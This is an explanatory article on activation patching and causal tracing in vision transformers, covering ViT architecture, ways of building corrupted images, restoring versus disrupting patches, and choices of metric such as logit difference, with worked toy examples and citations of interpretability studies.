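# Activation patching and causal tracing in vision transformers

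## Vision transformers and the three-run experiment

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network an output depends on. A researcher runs the network on two related inputs, copies an internal value (an activation) from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. The method comes from work on language models. Since 2023, researchers have also used it on vision transformers, a common kind of network that turns images into vectors that a classifier or a larger system can use.

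A vision transformer begins by cutting its input into a grid of squares called patches, which are unrelated to activation patching. Here, an *image patch* is one of those squares, a *patch token* is the vector that represents it inside the network, and *patching* always means replacing activations.

### From pixels to the class token

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, built the vision transformer (ViT) by feeding squares of an image to a transformer, the architecture behind language models, as if the squares were words. Their smallest version, ViT-Base or ViT-B, has 12 layers and 86 million parameters. A suffix gives the width of the squares in pixels, so ViT-B/16 cuts a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into 14 × 14 = 196 image patches. Each holds 16 × 16 pixels in three colour channels, or 768 numbers. The network multiplies this list by a learned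 matrix and gets a vector, the patch token, which also has 768 numbers. (The match is a coincidence. In ViT-B/32 an image patch has 3,072 numbers and the token still has 768.)

The network adds a position embedding to each patch token, a learned vector that depends only on the patch's place in the grid. Without it, an image with its patches shuffled would give the same result as the original. The network also puts one extra token, the class token or CLS, at the front of the sequence. This token starts as a learned vector with no image content. With it included, 197 tokens enter the first layer.

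Every layer has an attention block followed by an MLP block, a small two-layer network. The attention block of ViT-B contains 12 attention heads working in parallel. For each token, a head computes weights over all 197 tokens and uses them to average a 64-number summary of each; the block then merges the 12 averages into one vector per token. The MLP block processes each token separately. Attention is therefore the only route by which something at one place in the image can affect the token of another place. With z for the full set of tokens, l for the layer and LN for a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

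z′ₗ = Attention(LN(zₗ₋₁)) + zₗ₋₁

zₗ = MLP(LN(z′ₗ)) + z′ₗ

Each block adds its output to the token's existing vector, and interpretability researchers call the running sum the residual stream. At a given layer and token, this sum is a vector of 768 numbers that holds everything later layers can still get from that position. Because the vector is a sum, an experimenter can replace either the whole vector or a single term, such as the output of one head.

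After the last layer, the classifier normalises the class token and passes it to a final linear layer, discarding the 196 patch tokens. Some newer models also have tokens called registers, which have no image position. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) gives evidence from one layer of a small model that registers function differently from patch tokens with unusually large values.

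### Three encoders, three kinds of output

A supervised ViT, trained on labelled photographs, is the simplest case. It outputs one score, or logit, for each class in its training data, typically the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset.

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder together on 400 million pairs of images and captions. For a batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point the same way) of the N matching pairs and lowers that of the N² − N mismatched ones. The image encoder ends with a linear projection into the space it shares with the text encoder. CLIP has no fixed classes, so to classify a picture, one compares its vector with those of phrases such as "A photo of a dog." and picks the closest. A patching experiment on CLIP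 therefore measures an image's similarity to a text that the experimenter chooses.

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained DINOv2 on images alone. A "student" network learned to match the outputs of a slowly changing "teacher" copy of itself, both on the class token, from different crops of one image, and on the patch tokens at positions hidden from the student. The trained encoder produces only features, so predicting a class requires a linear classifier trained on top of the frozen encoder. With the largest model, this reached 86.5% accuracy on ImageNet.

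The readout is whatever turns the activations into the measured number. With DINOv2, the experimenter has to supply a readout before there is any output for patching to change, and an activation that matters for one readout may be irrelevant to another.

### The three runs

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, provide one of the simplest examples. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 to count black shapes on an empty grid, which it learned to do without error. They then took an image with two shapes, a square and a rectangle.

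In the clean run, the network processes this image and outputs 2, and the researchers save its activations. In the corrupted run, they delete the rectangle, and the network outputs 1. In the patched run, they feed in the image without the rectangle again, but at one chosen layer they overwrite the tokens at the rectangle's former position with the saved ones from the clean run. The remaining layers then process this mixture. When Huang and Chang patched an early layer, the output changed from 1 to 2, although the input contained a single square. Patching later layers had no such effect, because the rectangle's position no longer affected the answer by then.

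A full experiment repeats the patched run for each layer and token. ViT-B/32 has 12 layers, 49 patch tokens and a class token, so a complete map of one image pair takes 12 × 50 = 600 patched runs. One can also copy activations in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, but this tests something different. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions are not symmetric.

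Their guide also points out that patching traces only the difference between the two inputs, which limits every result of this kind. Swapping activations between a sentence about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden can expose the components that handle the leader's identity, but not those that respond equally to any political leader, because they hold the same values in both runs. In the counting example, components that register black shapes in general could be essential to the task and still not appear on the map.

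The method needs little change for CLIP. *Where To Look?* (Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) runs the three passes through CLIP's image encoder and measures similarity to phrases like "the lady with the blue shirt". It scores each restored token by the share of the lost similarity it recovers.

### Where the method comes from

The logic of the three-run experiment is older than transformers. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which dates from 2001, discusses a drug that gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, which may itself act on the disease. To measure how much of the drug's effect comes through the aspirin, Pearl proposes withholding the drug and giving each patient the aspirin they would have taken if they had been on it. A patched run has the same form, with the corrupted image as the untreated patient and the copied activation as the dose of aspirin that patient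 would have taken if treated.

In medicine this quantity is hard to estimate because nobody can observe one patient both treated and untreated at the same time. A network can be run twice, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) pointed out when they brought the approach to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They were dissatisfied with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a property from an activation, because a probe can find information that the model never uses. They tested the approach on gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" about 0.14 times the probability of "she"; after "The man said that", the ratio was about 13. Vig and colleagues kept the "nurse" sentence as the input, set individual neurons or attention heads to their values from the "man" sentence, and recorded how far the ratio moved. They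 found that a small part of the network accounted for much of the effect.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the version with clean, corrupted and restored runs, which they called causal tracing, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave a larger GPT-2 prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added random noise to the vectors of the subject's name, and restored one clean vector at a time. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the model's original answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points.

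In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) applied causal tracing to BLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures, and described their tool as the first of its kind for vision-language models. BLIP has an image encoder, a question encoder that draws on the image vectors, and a decoder that produces the answer. Palit and colleagues added noise to all 577 image vectors and then restored single states in the question encoder and the decoder. Restoring a state had much effect only in the last layer of the question encoder and the last three layers of the decoder. They suggested that either the image plays no part until late in the computation or the late layers override weaker contributions from earlier ones, but the experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. It also could not test the vision transformer itself, because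 they added the noise after the image encoder had finished and restored states only on the text side.

Much later work on vision-language models also patches outside the encoder, which has its own complications. For example, *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes separate adapters for four model families, because image information enters each language model by a different route.

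Work inside the encoder needed software that could pause a vision transformer mid-run and change its activations. Sonia Joseph built Prisma for this purpose, modelling it on TransformerLens, a library that does the same for language models. *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, her 2024 post announcing the library, reported that patching the class token's entry in one attention head (layer 11, head 4) flipped a prediction from tabby cat to Border collie. The post left open whether that head does the same for other pictures of cats and dogs. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) described a toolkit with a common interface to more than 75 image and video transformers, including supervised ViTs, CLIP and the DINO family. The toolkit stores activations, lets the user replace them mid-run, and includes over 80 trained sparse autoencoders,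 auxiliary networks that split an activation into more interpretable features. Huang and Chang adapted it for their counting experiment.

### What differs from a text decoder

Much of the language-model practice transfers, since the layers are nearly the same, but the inputs differ. A researcher can corrupt "The Colosseum is in" by replacing one word to get "The Louvre is in", which is equally good English and differs in exactly one fact. An image patch is a block of continuous pixel values, so there is no vocabulary to draw a substitute from. It is also unclear what a substitute should change. In Joseph's example, a yellow square on a goldfinch might stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". How the researcher chooses to make the second image therefore affects what the experiment can find.

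Attention also differs between GPT and vision transformers. In GPT, a token draws only on the tokens before it, so noise on "Space Needle" cannot reach the words to its left. Their activations are identical in both runs, and patching them does nothing. In a vision transformer, every token attends to every other from the first layer on. After one layer, all 197 tokens can differ between the clean and corrupted runs, including those for background squares where no pixel changed. A patch token's position is therefore a reliable guide to its content only at the very start, which makes it much harder to draw conclusions about a part of the picture from the importance of its token.

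Finally, a text decoder predicts the next word from the last token. An image has no equivalent token, so classifiers usually rely on the class token instead. This token is the same for all images at the input and gathers information from the image through attention, layer by layer.

### A check that has to come out exact

One version of the experiment has a known answer. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, write the swap at layer l as

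h̃ = (1 − M) ⊙ h⁺ + M ⊙ h⁻

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations from the original image and from a copy without some visual cue, and M is a mask with 1 for each token to replace and 0 for the rest. If M covers every token, h̃ is just h⁻. Each layer of a ViT depends only on the tokens that the previous layer passed on, with no side channel back to the image, so the remaining layers must produce the other run's output exactly, apart from rounding. This holds at every layer and in both directions. The swap has to include the class token and any registers, and it has to replace the residual stream itself; replacing only what one block adds leaves the older contents of the stream in place.

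A second check applies to classifiers that use only the class token for their prediction. Replacing that token after the last layer with the one from the other run must reproduce the other run's output, and replacing all the patch tokens there must leave the output unchanged.

These checks catch faulty code, and they also show that a whole-layer swap cannot locate anything, since every layer scores 100%. *Activation Patching in Vision Transformers*, a student project from 2023, illustrates the problem. It compared colour photographs with grayscale copies in a 12-layer ViT and restored the clean hidden states of all image tokens, three adjacent layers at a time. Averaged over 1,000 images, the effect was largest around the fourth layer and in the final layers, which the write-up interprets as a sign of where the network processes colour. But replacing the full residual stream would have given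 complete recovery at every layer. Leaving out the class token would not explain the result either, because the effect should then fade towards the final layers. The code may have swapped only the outputs of the attention blocks, which would be a legitimate experiment with a different meaning, or it may have contained an error, and the write-up does not make clear which.

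## How the corrupted image is made

Patching traces only the difference between the two runs, so the choice of corrupted image determines which parts of the network can show up in the results. Two researchers studying the same model on the same photograph can get different maps because they used different corrupted images.

### One zebra, three counterparts

In this invented example, a classifier scores a photograph of a zebra on grass by adding 3 points for the stripes, 3 for the horse-like body and 2 for the grass, since most zebras in the training photographs stood on grass. The clean image therefore scores 8 for "zebra". The last three columns give the share of the gap between the clean and corrupted scores that comes from each kind of evidence.

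| Second image | Its score | Gap | Stripes | Body | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0 | 8 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| The grass alone | 2 | 6 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| A horse on the same grass | 5 | 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Using noise as the second image tests which activations carry any visual evidence for a zebra, while using the empty grass tests which ones carry what the animal adds to its surroundings. Using the horse tests which ones distinguish a zebra from a horse. The classifier is the same in every row and gets a quarter of its clean score from the grass, but only the noise pair can reveal the grass's contribution. A real network will not add up its evidence this simply, since stripes probably count for more when legs are also visible, but evidence that is the same in both images still drops out of the comparison.

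Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow contrasts, like the horse example, for exploration because they help identify what each component tracks. They recommend confirming a proposed mechanism with a wide set of inputs that varies everything the mechanism should handle.

### Degrading the whole picture

Gaussian noise is the easiest corruption to make, since it only requires adding a random number from a bell curve to each value. At moderate strength it destroys fine detail but leaves average colours and the rough layout, because positive and negative errors cancel over larger areas. At high strength little survives. The noise also introduces speckle, which ordinary photographs rarely contain. Kumar S and colleagues added it to the image, so the whole encoder processed the damage. *Dual-Pathway Circuits*, the study of hallucination in vision-language models, added noise of three standard deviations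 to the visual tokens as they entered the language model, which reduced accuracy to chance. This noise, like that in the BLIP experiment by Palit and colleagues, was added too late to test the encoder.

Blur averages each pixel with its neighbours, so fine detail disappears first. In a photograph of a zebra on grass, heavy blur removes the stripes and leaves a grey shape on green. Colours, layout and rough outlines remain. Photographs are often out of focus, so blur introduces little that is absent from a model's training data. However, blurring the whole image cannot isolate the zebra, because the grass loses its texture too.

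Diffusion-based corruption borrows from a family of image generators, denoising diffusion probabilistic models (DDPMs). These learn to make pictures by reversing a process that destroys them in small steps, each of which fades the picture slightly and adds a little noise. After t steps the image is

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where x₀ is the original, ε is random noise and ᾱₜ is a number that falls from 1 towards 0. Plain noise leaves the original at full strength underneath; here the original itself fades out. An experimenter can also let the generator reverse the steps, which gives a natural-looking picture with invented detail.

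A blank image removes all content. Every patch is then identical, so the patch tokens enter a vision transformer differing only in their position embeddings. The model can still give the answers it would give without an image, and many of these can be correct when a question has only a few possible answers. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*. They replaced the image tokens with those of a plain grey image, layer by layer, and rescaled the results by the share of correct answers that survived when the grey image was used from the start. If 40% survive at the start and 70% survive a replacement at some later layer, the model has kept half of the correct answers that depended on the image, since (70 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 0.5.

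### Removing the object and keeping the background

Removing the zebra but keeping the grass means cutting out the animal and filling in the hole. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) used pairs of this kind to search for the connections that a supervised ViT-B and a CLIP model need to recognise a class. For each class they used 128 photographs that the model classified correctly, and they took the corrupted versions from ForAug, a dataset built to train classifiers that depend less on where objects usually appear.

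*ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic procedure for removing the labelled object from an image. Grounded SAM, a segmentation system, searches for the object using a short text prompt, such as "a sorrel, a type of horse". The broader word helps with rare names, and repeating the search with progressively broader words produces up to three candidate masks per image. An object-removal model, either LaMa or Attentive Eraser, then fills each masked region with plausible surroundings.

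Six pretrained classifiers help to choose among the candidates. Let F be the average probability they give the correct class when they see only the cut-out object on grey, B the same average for the filled-in background, and s the size of the object divided by that of the background. The procedure keeps the mask with the highest

score = log F + log(1 − B) + 2 log(1 − |s − 0.1|)

The first term rewards masks that capture the object, the second penalises backgrounds that still look like the class, and the third penalises masks that cover too much of the picture. A mask that misses the zebra's head and leaves B at 0.4 instead of 0.05 scores about 0.46 lower on the second term. Finally, Nauen and colleagues discard any background that is at least 80% filled in, which removes about a tenth of them.

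This works well for training data, but a patching experiment needs a mask that covers the whole object. The score only ranks the candidate masks for one image, so the best of three poor masks can still leave half of a zebra visible. On average, 91% of a mask's area fell inside the box that human annotators had drawn around the object, but a mask can lie entirely inside the box and still miss the zebra's legs.

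A more basic limit is that the search cannot detect connections that carry background cues, even if the model relies on them. These connections have "no activation difference" between the runs, which Żukowska and colleagues regard as an advantage because it steers the search towards the object. Their method keeps clean values on the connections in the proposed circuit and puts corrupted values on all the others. With the zebra and the empty grass, a connection that carries the grass has the same value in both runs. The search therefore discards it, but it still contributes to the score in every later test. In the invented example, the test would give the full score of 8, with 6 points from the circuit and 2 from the grass through discarded connections. So a circuit found this way may recognise zebras very accurately without showing that the model ignores the background.

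The background activations differ slightly between the clean and corrupted images because the grass tokens attend to the patches where the zebra was. Replacing the zebra with grass also gives the corrupted image more background evidence than the clean one. A background pathway may therefore leave a faint trace on the map, possibly with the opposite sign, but the size of that trace does not measure how much the model relies on the background.

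### Putting the object on another background

One can find the pathways that carry information about the grass by keeping the zebra and changing its surroundings. In the invented example, a zebra on a city street scores 6, and the whole gap of 2 comes from the grass.

Nauen and colleagues make such composites by pasting the cut-out objects onto the filled-in backgrounds of other photographs, from the same class or from any class. They found that classifiers do better when the background comes from the object's own class, so these models rely on the background, which inpainted pairs would not reveal. They also showed that the new background must be empty. A small ViT trained on objects pasted over ordinary photographs, which still contained their own objects, reached 43.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 68.7% when the backgrounds were filled in.

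For training, they vary the size and position of each object at random. A patching pair should hold both fixed, since otherwise the zebra's tokens move and the effects of background and location can't be separated. Composites also introduce seams around the object and mismatches in light and scale. It helps to make both images composites, pasting the zebra back onto its own filled-in background for the clean run, so that both have seams.

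### Changing one property

A minimally different image, like the horse on the same grass, is the closest equivalent to swapping a word in a sentence. It removes the distinguishing property and preserves the rest. It also adds evidence for a rival answer, so a patch can restore the original answer either by bringing back stripes or by overwriting signs of a horse.

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, set out to build such pairs without generating any images. Their method, NOTICE, looks for two existing photographs whose labels differ in one element, which they call a semantic image pair. They used three labelled collections:

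- SVO-Probes describes each picture by a subject, a verb and an object, and already supplies counterparts that differ in one of them, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass.
- MIT-States labels objects with their states, such as a modern or an ancient building. Golovanevsky and colleagues kept the object and chose another state of the same type (colour, shape or texture), using word similarity to avoid near-synonyms such as "huge" and "large".
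- The Facial Expressions dataset contains small greyscale faces with seven emotions. They grouped these as positive, negative or neutral and paired faces from opposing groups.

They then wrote a question with two options for each pair, such as "Is this person feeling happy or angry?", and kept the question the same when they swapped the image. For each collection they selected 500 examples that BLIP answered correctly. The correct option came first in half of these, so that a preference for one position could not bias the result. They patched the parts of BLIP and LLaVA that combine image and text, but did not patch inside the image encoders.

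They argue against noise because it produces unnatural inputs, on which a model may behave in ways it never does otherwise. They overstate the evidence for this by citing Zhang and Nanda (2023), *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, as having shown that noise can give illusory results. Zhang and Nanda argued that noise can break a model's normal mechanisms, but they called their evidence tentative and wrote that they did not claim results from noise were illusory.

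Two separate photographs also differ in more than the label. The goat may be larger, stand elsewhere and have a fence behind it. Golovanevsky and colleagues reply that vision transformers recognise objects in many contexts, so small differences in the surroundings should not matter. But the model's activations can change even when its answer does not, and patching transfers every difference between the runs, including those caused by the fence. In experiments inside an encoder, a token that covers the puppy's ear in one photograph may also cover plain grass in the other, in which case restoring that single token has no clear meaning.

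In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) raised the objection about unintended changes and edited the original photograph instead. They had GPT-4o change one detail in a question, such as "red" to "green", then located the corresponding object, outlined it with a segmentation tool and used the image editor PowerPaint to redraw only that region. They inspected the results by hand and rejected about 10% because the edit had failed or had changed something outside the region. This method can put the horse exactly where the zebra stood, provided the editor draws it convincingly.

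Adding text is a special case because the added material is the evidence being studied. In a typographic attack, a CLIP model may label a photograph of a dog "orange" because someone has written that word across it. To find the connections responsible, Żukowska and colleagues used the image with text as the clean input and the original photograph as the corrupted one. They added one large word that did not hide the object, many small words, or words along the border. The two images differ only in the pixels under the letters. Comparing them does not separate the effect of the word's meaning from the effect of having any writing in the image, but a second overlay with a meaningless string of the same length would help.

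### How much the result depends on the corruption

The clearest evidence that results depend on the corruption comes from language models. Zhang and Nanda repeated earlier experiments using both noise and word replacement. On factual questions put to GPT-2 XL, noise gave a clear peak in the MLP blocks around layer 16. This peak was two to five times as high as the one under replacement, which hardly stood out. In a task about names, the two corruptions identified different sets of attention heads. Noise made one head that normally helps by detecting a repeated name appear harmful, and the head's attention pattern had largely disappeared. On some arithmetic problems, however, replacement gave the sharper peak.

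Golovanevsky and colleagues made a similar comparison for images. When they patched the MLP blocks of BLIP, early and middle layers appeared important with semantic pairs, but only the last layers did with noise. They also used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to repaint one element of a photograph, and the resulting maps resembled those from the semantic pairs. This is good evidence that the choice of corruption matters, but weaker evidence that semantic pairs are the right choice. They infer that partly from earlier studies of language models in which middle layers were important. One of those studies, by Meng and colleagues, used noise on GPT-2, and the middle-layer peak it reported nearly vanished when Zhang and Nanda replaced words instead.

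Kumar S and colleagues compared diffusion with blur in experiments on vision encoders. For LLaVA-1.5, the most influential token recovered on average 95% of the lost similarity under diffusion and 64% under blur. For Qwen-2.5, it recovered less under diffusion (54%) than under blur (80%). The diffusion figures varied much more from run to run, with standard deviations of 37 and 38 percentage points, against less than 1 and about 9 for blur. Some of the difference between corruptions may therefore be due to chance, and any random corruption needs several repetitions per image. Under both corruptions, a token's influence was only weakly related to whether it lay on the object.

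Bhutani and colleagues found much more agreement. They studied blur, noise and low light in seven vision-language models, and for each model they looked for the mildest setting of each corruption that lowered accuracy by about 15 points. They then restored all the image tokens at successive layers of the language model and recorded the layer after which fewer than half of the recoverable answers came back. Within a model, this layer differed by at most 1.44 layers between the three corruptions on one benchmark and by at most 1.10 on another. The models had 28 to 48 layers.

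These findings are compatible. Blur, noise and darkness all make the whole picture harder to see, and Bhutani and colleagues matched them for damage and looked only for a single layer. Noise and a change from puppy to goat remove different information, so there is less reason to expect the same map. The agreement between blur, noise and darkness may not extend beyond synthetic damage. Bhutani and colleagues also tested 543 photographs taken in real darkness. They could not restore anything, because no bright versions of the same scenes existed, but they could insert the tokens of a grey image. Answers began to survive this 2.25 to 2.57 layers earlier than on their ordinary test images.

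### Checking a pair

An edit should leave the rest of the picture unchanged, which can be checked exactly in a vision transformer. Before the first attention block, each patch token depends only on its own square and its position, so every token outside the edited squares must be identical in the two runs. If any differ, the editor has changed other pixels or the two files were resized or compressed differently. Some diffusion editors re-encode the entire picture and change pixel values throughout. Copying the original pixels back outside the mask fixes this.

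Artefacts inside the mask are harder to exclude. Golovanevsky and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion sometimes added extra fingers to a hand, and that it coped better with plain words such as "grass" than with "meadow". An encoder might respond to a smeared texture or a faint outline where the zebra was, and the resulting map would show how the model handles bad editing. A sham edit, which removes and refills a patch of grass of the same size and shape but leaves the zebra in place, can test for this. If the output changes noticeably, or if the same components show an effect as in the real experiment, the editing itself contributes to the effect. One can also repeat the experiment with a second inpainting model, since LaMa and Attentive Eraser are unlikely to leave the same traces.

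The edit must also change the model's output. A recovery score divides by the gap between the clean and corrupted outputs, so it is meaningless when that gap is close to zero. Even a plausible edit can fail this requirement. Żukowska and colleagues tested 29 words on CLIP by overlaying them on images. In large letters, "orange" changed the prediction to orange for 56.5% of images and "zebra" changed it to zebra for 22.7%, but "projectile" never changed it to projectile. They extracted circuits for only 13 words that worked. Wang and colleagues check each image pair and keep it only if the model answers correctly on the original and wrongly on the edited version. Bhutani and colleagues do the same, and 61 to 85 of their 149 images passed, depending on the model.

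This filter can discard direct evidence that a model uses the background. If the model still answers "zebra" when it sees only the grass, the pair fails the test and is dropped. A study that removes objects but keeps backgrounds, then discards every image whose label survives, therefore excludes background reliance twice. It leaves the background unchanged, and it drops the images where the background was enough for the model to give the same answer. Selecting on correct answers can also leave an unusual sample. BLIP got only 16.1% of the SVO-Probes questions right under the strict scoring that Golovanevsky and colleagues used, so their maps for that collection describe a small and perhaps easy part of it. A study can make these exclusions visible by reporting how many pairs failed and what the model predicted on them.

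## Which way to patch and how to score the result

Once the experimenter has a usable image pair, they must choose which run receives the copied activation and what number to record afterwards. A *restoring patch* puts a clean activation into the corrupted run, and a *disrupting patch* puts a corrupted activation into the clean run. Papers on language models usually call these denoising and noising, even when the corruption doesn't involve added noise.

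Let m be the measured number, such as a classifier's score for "zebra". The recovery score of a restoring patch is

recovery = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

It is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if the patch brings back the whole clean output. In the invented example, the zebra scored 8 and the horse on the same grass scored 5. If restoring one token lifts the score from 5 to 6.5, that token recovers 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. The counterpart for a disrupting patch is

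damage = (m_clean − m_patched) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

which is 1 when the patch lowers the output all the way to its corrupted value.

### Two tokens, three networks

Suppose an image has two tokens, a and b, each equal to 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Three different networks compute a score from a and b and output "zebra" when the score is positive.

| Network's output | Clean | Corrupted | After restoring a | Recovery | After disrupting a | Damage |
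|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5·max(a, b) − 1 | 4 | −1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 5·min(a, b) − 1 | 4 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 2.5a + 2.5b − 1 | 4 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The max network needs only one of the two tokens, so restoring a is enough to recover the output, and disrupting a has no effect while b is intact. The min network needs both, so restoring a alone has no effect, and disrupting a alone is enough to remove the output. In the additive network, each token supplies half of the evidence in either patching direction.

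Heimersheim and Nanda, writing about language models, describe the first two cases as OR and AND gates. A restoring patch tests whether an activation is sufficient to bring the behaviour back while everything else at that layer is corrupted. A disrupting patch tests whether it is necessary while everything else is clean. Neither property implies the other. Disrupting only single tokens would wrongly suggest that the max network uses neither a nor b, because the remaining token keeps the output unchanged, and restoring only single tokens would wrongly suggest the same about the min network. A score of 0 in one direction therefore does not show that a token is unused, and both directions are needed to judge whether it is sufficient, necessary, both or neither.

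Redundancy in real networks is often partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite research on language models in which other components made up for about 70% of a lost component's effect. A disrupting patch would then show only the remaining 30%.

A recovery of 1 is also weak evidence of where the model computes the answer. In another of their examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron uses the two words together to produce "Prize". Restoring only the head fails because "Peace" is still corrupted, but restoring only the neuron recovers the answer because its saved value already reflects all the earlier processing of the clean input. For the same reason, restoring the class token after the last layer of an image classifier gives a recovery of 1, wherever in the network the stripes were recognised.

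### One activation or a group

Adding the scores for single tokens does not reliably give the score for restoring those tokens together. Restoring a or b alone recovers 1 in the max network and 0 in the min network, so the single-token scores sum to 2 and 0, but restoring both tokens recovers 1 in either network. An object in a photograph usually covers many image patches with overlapping evidence, so a map of single-token scores can make all of those patches look unimportant or all look decisive.

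Some group experiments in opposite directions are the same experiment. Restoring a in the corrupted run and disrupting b in the clean run both give the tokens (1, 0). The later layers therefore receive identical inputs, and the recovery of a is always 1 minus the damage of b. Bhutani and colleagues point out that this happens in vision-language models when one splits a prompt into image tokens and the text that follows them. Putting degraded image tokens into the clean run is the same as putting clean text tokens into the degraded run, because whatever precedes the image is the same in both runs.

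They used this to measure redundancy. In early layers of the language model, only the clean image tokens can restore the right answers, and in late layers only the clean text tokens can. In the layers between, either group alone restores about half the answers or more, much as in the max network. This overlap was 1.32 layers wide in LLaVA-1.5 and 4.36 in Gemma 4, and five other models fell between those values.

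In an image encoder, the same identity means that restoring the class token is equivalent to disrupting every other token at that layer. The identity saves no work for a single patch token, since restoring it is equivalent to disrupting the other 196 tokens.

The identity holds only when the two groups together make up the whole residual stream at one layer. It fails for a set of attention heads spread over several layers. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains why for language models. Restoring the set in the corrupted run also lets clean information spread from those heads to later components outside the set, which may then contribute to the recovery. Running the clean input and disrupting everything outside the set is the stricter test of whether the set is enough, because the clean information has to pass through the set.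 Żukowska and colleagues apply this test to individual connections.

Choosing which group of tokens to restore is difficult because there are so many possible groups. With 197 tokens, there are 19,306 pairs at each layer. Bhutani and colleagues ranked the image tokens by a gradient-based estimate of their effect, then restored the top 1, 4, 16 and so on. They recorded how many tokens they had to restore to recover half of the answers recovered by restoring all the image tokens. In the four tested models with an image encoder, this took 12 to 23 tokens inside the encoder, while restoring tokens in random order took roughly four to fifteen times as many.

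For LLaVA-1.5, which has 576 image tokens, the figures were about 15 for the ranked order and 127 for random orders. Ranking tokens by how much the degradation had changed them did worse than random ordering, at 199, so the size of an activation's change is a poor substitute for patching it.

A group can also span layers. Zhang and Nanda restored the MLP outputs of several neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL together and compared the effect with the sum of the single-layer effects. At its peak, the joint effect was 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. They suggest that a window may keep corrupted information from re-entering between the restored layers, or that the layers may do something together that none does alone. They recommend patching single layers first and attributing a window's result to the window as a whole.

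### Logits, probabilities and flipped predictions

Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference as the metric for language models, as do Heimersheim and Nanda. In the zebra and horse example, this is the zebra logit minus the horse logit. A component that responds to any four-legged animal raises both logits, so its effect cancels out. The logit difference also suits transformers because their logits are close to a linear function of the final residual stream. Each component's direct contribution to the difference therefore depends little on what the other components do.

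The same change in logit difference can look trivial or decisive when measured as a change in probability, depending on the starting point. With two classes, raising the logit difference from −6 to −4 moves the probability of "zebra" from 0.2% to 1.8%, while raising it from −1 to 1 moves the probability from 27% to 73%. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, computes its recovery scores from logits because they vary more smoothly than probabilities.

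Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-2 sentences in which it had to choose between two names. Earlier research had identified two attention heads that lower the score of the correct name. After the corruption, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could reduce it by at most 0.03. One head reduced it by 0.022, which fell below their detection threshold. They detected both heads with the logit difference, which has no lower bound. An ImageNet classifier shown an empty meadow may well give "zebra" a probability close to zero, which would cause the same problem.

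The logit difference can also mislead, as Heimersheim and Nanda describe, because a patch can raise it without restoring any support for the correct answer. Suppose the zebra logit minus the horse logit is 5 in the clean run and −5 in the corrupted run, where the model is confident of a horse. A patch that only scrambles the computation, so that the model favours neither animal, brings the difference to 0 and gives a recovery of 0.5. Recording the two logits separately exposes this, because the horse logit falls but the zebra logit does not rise.

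The logit difference requires a rival class, and an image corrupted by removing an object, such as a zebra, does not supply one. One can use the class that the model predicts for the corrupted image, or average the logits of the other classes. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which restores attention and MLP outputs inside image encoders, subtracts the mean logit of the wrong answer options from the logit of the right one.

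Scoring is harder when the categories contain many classes. ImageNet has over a hundred dog breeds and only a few domestic cats, so comparing dogs with cats means comparing two lists of unequal length. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), on language models, notes that subtracting one sum of logits from the other doesn't work because logits have no fixed zero, and that comparing averages is not entirely satisfactory either. It instead sums the probabilities on each side and takes the difference. Another option is the logarithm of the ratio of the two sums, which avoids the compression of probabilities near 0 and 1.

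A flipped prediction is the easiest result to explain, and sometimes it is the right one to measure. Bhutani and colleagues wanted to know whether a patch repairs a wrong answer, so they counted the repaired answers. But flips can be very misleading about how activations combine. In the additive network above, restoring a gives 1.5, which is positive, so the answer returns to "zebra". Disrupting a also gives 1.5, so the answer stays "zebra". If we look only at flips, we can't tell the additive network from the max network.

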